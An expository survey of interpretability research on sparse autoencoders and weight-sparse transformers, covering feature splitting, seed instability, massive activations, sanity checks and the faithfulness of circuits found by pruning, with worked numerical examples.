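In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues studied a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained L1 autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on its activations from 8 billion tokens, and studied one with 4,096 units in most detail.

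A team member rated the interpretability of 162 neurons and autoencoder units without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, unlike those in the earlier test of softmax linear units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median autoencoder unit scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

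In a test of reconstruction, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured by the loss. An autoencoder with 131,072 units preserved 94.5%.

The causal tests altered single units. One unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the unit. Setting this unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding units at a high value made the model generate text that matched the units' interpretations. Since the autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output, these effects are evidence that the model uses the directions and that they don't only describe patterns in the data.

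### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million units on its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 units were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

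Some units represented quite abstract properties. One responded to many kinds of programming error in several languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team raised its activation to three times the highest observed value, the model reported an error in correct code. Another unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the team raised this unit's activation to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

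Such values lie far outside the normal range, so these experiments are better evidence of the effects a direction can have than of its usual role. Setting an active unit to zero keeps the model closer to normal operation. Templeton and colleagues did this for a text in which John wants to be alone and the model has to predict how he feels. The two units that contributed most to the answer "sad" represented sadness and a wish to be alone. Some of the most active units only tracked the words "be" and "alone", so the units that mattered could not be identified by their activity level.

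The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had units for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million units were dead. A concept had an even chance of getting its own unit when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of living units. An autoencoder would therefore need about a billion living units to have an even chance of giving a unit to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

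Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-unit TopK autoencoder on GPT-4's activations and showed how much a reconstruction score depends on the baseline. The autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the model's performance compared with setting the residual stream to zero, but that baseline does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. With the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

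Interpretability scores have a similar problem, in that they can be high even when an explanation is too broad. One feature in earlier work responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly. The problem grows as autoencoders get larger and their units become more specific.

### Why a unit cannot depend on another

The autoencoder's objective also shapes what it finds. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives properties that an optimal dictionary must have whatever the true parts of the data are. The objective is the usual one for L1 dictionary learning, with directions of length 1, except that the penalty strength is written as 2λ, each reconstruction includes a bias b, and activations can't be negative. Dorrell lets each code take its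 optimal value, so the results don't come from a weak encoder.

One result is that a unit can't be active only while another unit is active, unless the two have the same direction. Suppose a unit for dogs has direction p, and a unit for labradors has direction c and activation z, and is active only when the dog unit is.

Now turn the labrador direction slightly towards the dog direction, from c to c + εp. The dog unit can then fall by εz whenever the labrador unit is active, and the reconstruction stays the same. The new labrador direction is longer than 1 by about ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between p and c. Shrinking it back to length 1 means raising the labrador unit's activation by about εz cos θ. The sum of the activations therefore changes by

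−εz(1 − cos θ),

which is negative unless the directions are identical. The original dictionary was not optimal. If the labrador unit were sometimes active alone, this change would need a negative activation from the dog unit, so it would not be available.

Dorrell's general condition allows many other pairs. For two units that are sometimes inactive, it uses one unit's activation divided by its mean, minus 1. While the other unit is off, the values of this quantity must span a range that includes −cos θ. If, while the other unit is off, the first is sometimes zero and sometimes at least twice its mean, the range covers everything from −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed. Sparse, independent features easily meet this requirement. The labrador feature is always zero when the dog feature is off, so the only value is −1 and θ must be 0.

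### Splitting and absorption in base64

Base64 encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Suppose a network has three perpendicular directions: one for base64 in general, one for letters in base64 and one for digits in base64. A dictionary with these three directions would describe the network correctly. The table compares it with a dictionary whose directions are (1, 0, 0), (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly.

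| Base64 token | Network's activations | L1 penalty, original directions | L1 penalty, changed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Letter | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Digit | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

The changed dictionary has a lower penalty, but its general base64 unit is active only for symbols and no longer for letters or digits, which researchers call feature absorption. In feature splitting, the data contain no symbols, so the general unit is never active and only the specific units remain.

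With only one unit for letters and digits, the autoencoder has to use a general direction for both. If letters and digits are equally common, the best direction is (0.82, 0.41, 0.41), which leaves a squared error of at least 0.5 per token. Widening the dictionary removes both this error and the general unit.

Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of splitting in their small transformer. Their 512-unit autoencoder had one unit for base64. The 4,096-unit autoencoder had three, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. The 16,384-unit autoencoder had many more. For Claude 3 Sonnet, successively larger autoencoders had one, two and then eleven units for San Francisco.

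The loss of the general unit is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general concept of base64. The specific units can still reveal something about the network. For example, the digit unit gave less support to another digit coming next, which fits how the tokenizer works: it merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The L1 penalty explains why the general unit disappeared, but the distinction between letters and digits came from the data, and the model used it.

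Peng and colleagues offer a TopK-based response to splitting. They predicted that a general unit lost in a medium-sized autoencoder would return in a larger one that allows enough active units. In their tests on models that turn texts into vectors, units for some general categories became less accurate and then recovered as the autoencoders grew. In one example, the dip in accuracy disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active units as the largest.

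This suggests that too tight a limit on active units causes much of the splitting under TopK. L1 still penalises activation size even when there are plenty of units. Peng and colleagues' proof for hierarchical features guarantees only that units become active on the right inputs, so their directions can still be mixtures, as in the changed base64 dictionary.

### A dictionary element for every ray

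Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller autoencoders summarise these features. Dorrell's analysis implies that an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty would approach a different result as its size increases.

Suppose a data point activates two perpendicular units at strengths 3 and 4. Their penalty is 7, but one unit pointing at the data point could reconstruct it at strength 5. If the dictionary has room, adding that unit lowers the loss. The same argument applies to any two units with different directions. In the limit of a large dictionary, each data point needs at most one active unit, and points share a unit only if they lie on the same ray from the bias b.

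For example, suppose two perpendicular features are each absent or present at strength 1 or 2, and more than half of the inputs contain neither. With a very small λ, the bias is zero. The inputs lie on five rays, one for each feature alone and three for combinations in the ratios 1:1, 1:2 and 2:1. A dictionary of unlimited size would have five elements, one per ray, for only two features. If the strengths varied continuously, the number of rays would keep growing with the dataset.

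The penalty strength λ sets how fine this division is. A new unit can lower the loss only if some data point's reconstruction error has a length greater than λ, so points within λ of the bias don't need a unit. As λ approaches zero, the bias approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

In one dimension, this is the ordinary median. A variable that sits at its minimum for more than half of the inputs then needs one unit, while a variable that is active more often needs two with opposite directions. Dorrell uses this to explain the pairs of opposite units that other researchers found in autoencoders for Gemma 2. Such a pair doesn't show that the model stores two separate concepts.

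Dorrell also proves that the problem becomes convex when the dictionary is wide enough. The same rescaling that turned weight decay into a group lasso lets the L1 penalty become a sum of squares. For fixed codes, the best dictionary then has an explicit formula. Substituting it leaves

Tr[(λI + Q̄)⁻¹X̄ᵀX̄] + Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ,

up to a constant factor. Here X holds the N data points, I is the identity matrix, bars mean that averages have been subtracted, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The table Q contains the similarity between every pair of codes, measured by their dot product. This expression is convex in Q, and so is the set of tables that non-negative codes can produce. The remaining obstacle is that a narrow dictionary can't produce all of them.

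With N(N + 1)/2 units that obstacle disappears, so every local minimum in Q is a global one. But 8 billion activations would require about 3 × 10¹⁹ units, and even checking whether a table belongs to the allowed set is computationally intractable in general, so the result is useful for theory rather than training.

Real autoencoders are far from this limit. In the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, an autoencoder with 32 active units would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained, however many units it had in total. A larger autoencoder can also find something new instead of splitting the units of a smaller one. For example, the two larger autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had a group of units for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

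Peng and colleagues defend the hope of finding a true list by restricting which dictionaries are allowed. They prove that if an exact sparse dictionary exists and the data are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that also fits exactly must use at least twice as many elements for some inputs. Their theorem excludes dictionaries in which small groups of elements are nearly dependent, including the kind L1 favours when width is unlimited, which has a separate element for every slightly different ray. A larger dictionary may therefore approach a true list, but only if one exists and the training objective prevents the dictionary from dividing it further.

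### Testing the dictionary on other data

Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of units in an L1 autoencoder for GPT-2, trained on the eighth block's residual stream using ordinary web pages. None of about 14 million pairs violated it, and neither did sampled groups of up to 100 units.

Dorrell then applied the same autoencoder to activations it had not been trained on. The number of violations increased with distance from the eighth block. English Wikipedia produced no violations between pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French text, a unit for French loan words was active so widely that a grammatical unit was never active without it. On code, a unit that represented islands and beaches on web pages responded to nested indentation.

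Researchers can therefore use the test to detect when a dictionary no longer suits the data. Passing is weak evidence about the model, because an optimal dictionary passes regardless of what the model represents. GPT-2, for example, may have hierarchical concepts even though no unit in its dictionary depends on another. A dictionary can also pass without being optimal, because the test's conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

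### The price of separating features that occur together

A tight limit on active units can also favour units that mix features. In the earlier example, only one unit could be active, features A and B occurred together in 20% of inputs, and B occurred alone in 10%. A unit combining A and B reduced the average squared error from 0.2 to 0.05.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* calculates what it would take to keep such features separate. Its rate is the average number of active units, and its distortion is the average squared error. If the true features are perpendicular and always have strength 1, every monosemantic autoencoder in its model satisfies

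rate + distortion = average number of features present.

In a monosemantic autoencoder, each active unit accounts for one feature, and each missing feature adds 1 to the error. The average number of features in the example is 0.5, so a monosemantic autoencoder would need a rate of at least 0.45 to bring the error down to 0.05. That is 50% more than the mixed autoencoder, which has the same error at a rate of 0.3.

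If the example allowed two active units, the monosemantic dictionary could reconstruct everything at a rate of 0.5. The exact formula depends on simplifying assumptions that real activations probably don't meet. The general result is that requiring less polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate or error, because it adds a constraint.

The same work used the theory to check measures of polysemanticity on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. A valid measure should show the same trade-off. No widely used measure clearly did, and scores based on language models' explanations performed worse than much simpler ones.

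### Different seeds, different units

If autoencoders found a unique list of features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched the units of two TopK autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

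Paulo and Belrose found that separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder shared only 42% of their units for Pythia-160M and 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's units appeared in none of the others. Many of these units were interpretable, so any single run misses some interpretable directions. Runs agreed more with longer training and less with more units. Autoencoders trained with L1 agreed more than those trained with TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a universal list of the model's features.

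Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most units reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. Removing random stable units damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a larger number used to compensate for unstable units being active less often. Many unstable units responded to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones more often represented phrases and broader meanings.

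The unstable units also occupied similar subspaces in different runs. This could happen if each run learned different axes for the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in artificial data, where autoencoders recovered a subspace but not the individual features in it. In GPT-2, however, the subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. Even unrelated directions would fall largely inside a subspace of that size, so the overlap is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than it may seem.

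### Massive activations in GPT-2

Some of the differences between sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds come from a single direction. Transformers often produce a few extremely large activations, which can make the first principal component account for nearly all the variance. It accounts for 97% in GPT-2's middle layer.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked TopK units by how much GPT-2's predictions worsened when they set each unit to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random.

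Suppose the large component of an activation is (8, 0). One unit with direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it at strength 8. So can two units with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 5, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't favour either solution as long as there are enough active units, so different runs use different combinations. Setting the first unit of the pair to zero leaves (4, −3), which is wrong vertically as well as horizontally. In four models, removing only the parts of the top units outside the large component reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from deleting whole units. Deleting a unit can therefore have a large effect because it no longer cancels parts of other units.

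L1 does distinguish the solutions, because it gives them penalties of 8 and 10. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the sum of activations to TopK, the share of top-50 units that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active units and the reconstruction error outside the main component changed by less than 1%.

The penalty raised the number of partly aligned units per run from 65 to 1,307, so it did not simply replace the combinations with one aligned unit. But far more of the partly aligned units matched between runs. The penalty made the runs converge on the same solution, which is not enough to show that the solution matches the model's own features.

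Another remedy is to remove the main component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top-50 units then matched across seeds. Agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked units but not most of the disagreement between seeds.

This also largely reconciles the two studies of GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues compared random samples of stable and unstable units, while Delisle and Tan looked at the highest-ranked units. Across all units, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated.

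Massive activations inflate reconstruction scores too. An autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main component.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model write an explanation of each autoencoder unit, then measured how well the explanation identified the tokens that activated the unit. In the larger models, the scores were often similar for trained and random networks. When they gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

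A random network gives the same token similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find units for particular words. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar difference when they shuffled the weights of their small transformer and found many single-token units but could make little sense of the others. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the units themselves and found only small similarities between those from a trained Pythia-70M and those from a randomised copy.

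These controls show that a high interpretability score is not evidence that the model learned a feature, but they do not show that the units in trained models are artefacts. Even in a random network, an autoencoder that finds word detectors may be describing the network correctly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They froze its encoder or its decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. On Gemma 2 2B, they report that these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, at predicting properties of a text from a few units, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, at editing specific facts by changing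 units.

The best reply is that the baselines could still learn a lot. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn when each unit should be active, and with a frozen encoder, the decoder can learn what each unit should contribute. In the less restrictive version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, the results show that a good score on these benchmarks doesn't establish that the learned directions are correct.

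Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder that limited the number of active units across a whole batch explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features, while ordinary TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and three other methods recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well whether or not it finds the true features.

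### Useful directions and the model's own units

A sparse autoencoder unit can be useful even if the model does not use the corresponding direction as a separate unit. Researchers can use it as a detector if its activity predicts a property of the text, and for steering if raising its activity changes the output in a predictable way.

The base64 example shows why causal tests may not reveal that a unit mixes two of the network's directions. The network has separate directions for base64 in general and for digits, but the autoencoder combines them into (0.71, 0, 0.71). This combined unit is active exactly on base64 digits. If later layers use both original directions, setting the unit to zero would harm predictions after those digits, and raising it would make the model act as if it had read one. The unit would therefore pass every test that the Arabic unit passed. To find the mixture, researchers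 would have to vary the two original directions separately and check whether later layers respond to each, but in a real model they don't know those directions in advance.

Agreement between separately trained language models is another kind of evidence. Bricken and colleagues trained two small transformers from different random seeds, then trained an autoencoder on each. A typical unit's activity correlated at 0.72 with that of its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it less likely that the units are accidents of one model or one training run. But both models learned from the same kind of text, and both autoencoders had the same L1 objective. If the models shared a general feature, that objective would split it in both autoencoders.

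## Networks trained or pruned to have few connections

A sparse autoencoder adds new units to a trained network, and its objective influences what those units represent. Researchers can instead restrict the network itself so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was non-zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

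### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are small transformers that predict the next token of Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels. Each training step updates the weights with AdamW, then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The two smallest in magnitude become zero. As with β-LASSO, a zeroed weight returns only if a single update takes its magnitude past the cutoff, here about 0.5. Gao and colleagues allow all the weights at first and steadily reduce the number allowed over the first half of training. This helped considerably, probably because useful weights have time to grow before the limit becomes tight.

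They also tried replacing the fixed limit with a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty. Strong penalties often drove every weight to zero, and even with a safeguard against this, the loss was slightly higher than with the fixed limit at every level of sparsity.

Because the limit fixes the number of non-zero weights, a model can become wider without gaining any. Doubling both the inputs and the outputs of a layer with 1,000 of each raises the number of possible connections from 1 million to 4 million. If the limit is 10,000 non-zero weights, the average neuron goes from 10 incoming connections to 5. The wider layer can still compute everything the narrower one could, and its connections can be arranged in more ways, so specifying their positions takes about 101,000 bits instead of 81,000.

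The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back. Gao and colleagues found that mild activation sparsity of this kind made the models more interpretable for a given level of performance, while strict activation sparsity made them less so. Their main results therefore come from models with both weight sparsity and mild activation sparsity.

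### Why a concept stays on few channels

Suppose one neuron writes a quantity to the residual stream and five other neurons read it. If the quantity has its own channel, this takes 6 non-zero weights. Spreading it equally over four channels takes 24. Weight decay can penalise both versions equally, as it did for a number spread over several neurons, but a limit on the number of non-zero weights favours the single channel because it leaves 18 more weights for other uses.

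Sharing a channel between unrelated concepts can also require more connections, because every neuron that reads one concept also receives the other and may need extra connections to tell them apart. Dense networks can also contain interference weights, which connect two features only because their directions overlap. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to rule these out, if one treats the network's own neurons and channels as the features. However, a neuron with few connections can still respond to several things.

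Sparser weights also made the residual stream sparser. Its activations are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, which rose as the number of non-zero weights fell. The limit of one active unit in four applies to what the layers read from and write to the residual stream, not to the stream itself. The stream probably became sparser because a channel with few incoming connections receives a large contribution less often.

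### Circuits for 20 Python tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two options for the next token. In one, it must close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string. Other tasks involve counting brackets or telling one kind of loop from another.

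For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons and channels, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. The search gives every node a switch and adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. It fixes each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

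Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient under this test.

Making the weights of a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening a model without adding non-zero weights improved both.

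### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

Ten layers later, both neurons feed into an attention head, which copies information between tokens. The current token has a query, each earlier token has a key and a value, and the head averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its kind to the last token.

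Suppose query times key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The opening mark receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 0.96, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs about 0.96 or −0.96, which is enough to choose the closing mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses 9. Some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. The circuit therefore explains how the model performs this task, but not everything its parts do.

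A circuit for closing nested lists made it possible to predict the sparse model's errors on new inputs. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and another closes two lists if the average is high enough. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore close a long nested list as if it were flat, and tests confirmed this. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so this weakness was not specific to sparse training.

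### Costs and remaining tangles

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, an H100 chip's units for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all its other units together perform about 60 trillion. A network with scattered zeros can't use the faster units efficiently. Many neurons also die during training, which wastes more computation.

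Interpretability did not improve by every measure. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each node's exact strength mattered by replacing the node with a switch between two values. For a given model size, circuits generally held up better under this replacement when the model had more non-zero weights, but they were smaller when it had fewer.

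These sparse models have not been scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while remaining interpretable. Even if they could be, more complex behaviour would probably produce circuits too large to inspect by hand.

### Bridges to a dense model

Because of these drawbacks, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest outputs, while the decoder is purely linear. Each bridge is therefore a sparse autoencoder whose code is the sparse model's residual stream.

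An ordinary sparse autoencoder only has to reconstruct activations, but here the code must also match what the sparse model computes from its own earlier layers. One part of the training loss measures how accurately the bridges translate in each direction. Another uses hybrid networks, which start as one model and switch to the other at a bridge, and measures how closely their predictions match the dense model's. With L layers, the two models can be combined in 2ᴸ ways, but training uses only hybrids that switch once.

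In one test, Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed one sparse channel to the value it would have had for a single mark, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. In another test, they altered a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also changed the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

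These two examples show that changing a single sparse channel can identify a direction that affects the dense model's output in the expected way, but the dense model may use different steps to compute the kind of quotation mark. Some success was likely because the training loss rewards translations that the dense model can use. A test for shared computation would check whether matching changes at earlier steps have matching effects in both models.

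### When pruning finds a circuit the model doesn't use

The search for a circuit can itself produce a misleading result. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns, but on a third task, about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

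Drori then altered one of the pronoun tasks so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy, so removing nodes can create a behaviour as well as reveal one. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

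Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one circuit, the original attention head attended mainly to the name, while the pruned head attended equally to every token and relied on values that were large only for names. Pruning changed the meaning of some nodes.

Another task was to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. During pruning the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 81%.

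Layer normalisation can help a pruned circuit succeed with too few nodes, because it divides the activation by its length. Suppose five nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the whole activation has length 10. After normalisation, the total of 5 in that direction becomes 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of the five nodes and the length falls to 2, the result is still 0.5. Drori's circuits were much larger when the original scale was kept during pruning.

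Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits, so some of the failures Drori found may not apply to Gao and colleagues' results. Drori's conclusion is about the pruning method, not about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

The measured overlap between two circuits can also depend on how tied scores are handled. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They measured overlap as the number of items in both circuits divided by the number in either. They compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero, and the overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each was 0.67. But many heads had the same score, and the procedure chose among them in numerical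 order. When Sheng and Fu chose among tied heads at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

As an extreme example, if all 1,000 heads in each of two models had the same score, choosing the first ten in both would give perfect overlap, even if the models had nothing in common. Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections and found an overlap of 0.16, about the same as their random baseline. They recommend that researchers report how they extract a circuit, how they break ties and how much overlap to expect by chance.

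### Explaining one weight at a time

Examining individual weights doesn't require choosing a task or searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set non-zero weights to zero one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to identify those places from nearby tokens. For example, one function returned true when the token was "import" or "from".

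They tested each function by turning the weight back on in only some places. Let L₀ be the original loss and L_off the loss with the weight off everywhere. L_true is the loss with the weight on only where the function is true, and L_false is the loss with it on only where the function is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀)/(L_off − L₀),
inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₀)/(L_off − L₀).

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping the weight on only where the function is true reduces that increase to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it on only where the function is false reduces the increase to 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9. A random function that was true for 40% of tokens would score about 0.4.

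Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true for no more than half the tokens. The table gives the percentage of weights that met both criteria on the text used to write the functions, on one new sample of text, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
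| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, which both came from Drori and share an architecture. The gap between 9.6% and 1.5% also shows how much the test's strictness matters. A conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, matching the results on one new sample.

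Individual weights have larger effects in the sparse models, and weights with large effects were easier to explain. This accounts for only part of the gap, because the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. The absolute rates are less certain than the order of the four models, because changing the language model that wrote the functions moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but left the order the same.

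The score also depends on the type of function. One weight in the string-closing circuit reduces the probability of a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the function use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. Such a function would still fail for a weight that depends on meaning or on more distant text.

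Even a high score shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. But it can reveal detail that a neuron's activity doesn't show. One neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers, and several of its nine incoming weights mattered for numbers of different lengths.

### Fewer weights without simpler circuits

Removing weights after training takes much less compute than sparse training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning also simplifies a network's computation, using DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. The main pruning method, Wanda, removes a weight if its size multiplied by the typical size of its input is small. Zhang retrained the pruned networks to recover accuracy and gave an unpruned copy the same extra training as a control.

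The connections did become more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups with few links between them. Zhang measured modularity against copies of the network with randomly rearranged weights. For 100 kinds of object, Zhang extracted the smallest circuit that reproduced the network's own yes-or-no decisions to a fixed standard. The pruned networks in the table received extra training on labelled images.

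| Network | Modularity | Circuit size, % of nodes | Circuit's share of surviving weights, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0 | 22.8 |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8 | 24.2 |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8 | 24.9 |

Circuits in the pruned networks contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the dense networks, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. They had slightly more nodes, and extra training alone explained part of this increase at 70% pruning. Fixing nodes at their average values also disrupts pruned networks more, which may make their circuits appear larger. When deleted nodes were replaced differently, circuits in one network with 90% pruning were no longer clearly larger than the dense network's circuits, nor were they clearly smaller.

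Zhang guarded against several of the problems that Drori found, for instance by preventing layer normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes. Zhang also tested the circuits independently by pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, then restoring some of those inside the dense network's circuit for one kind of object. This undid 93% of the damage to predictions for that kind of object, summed over all 100 kinds. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

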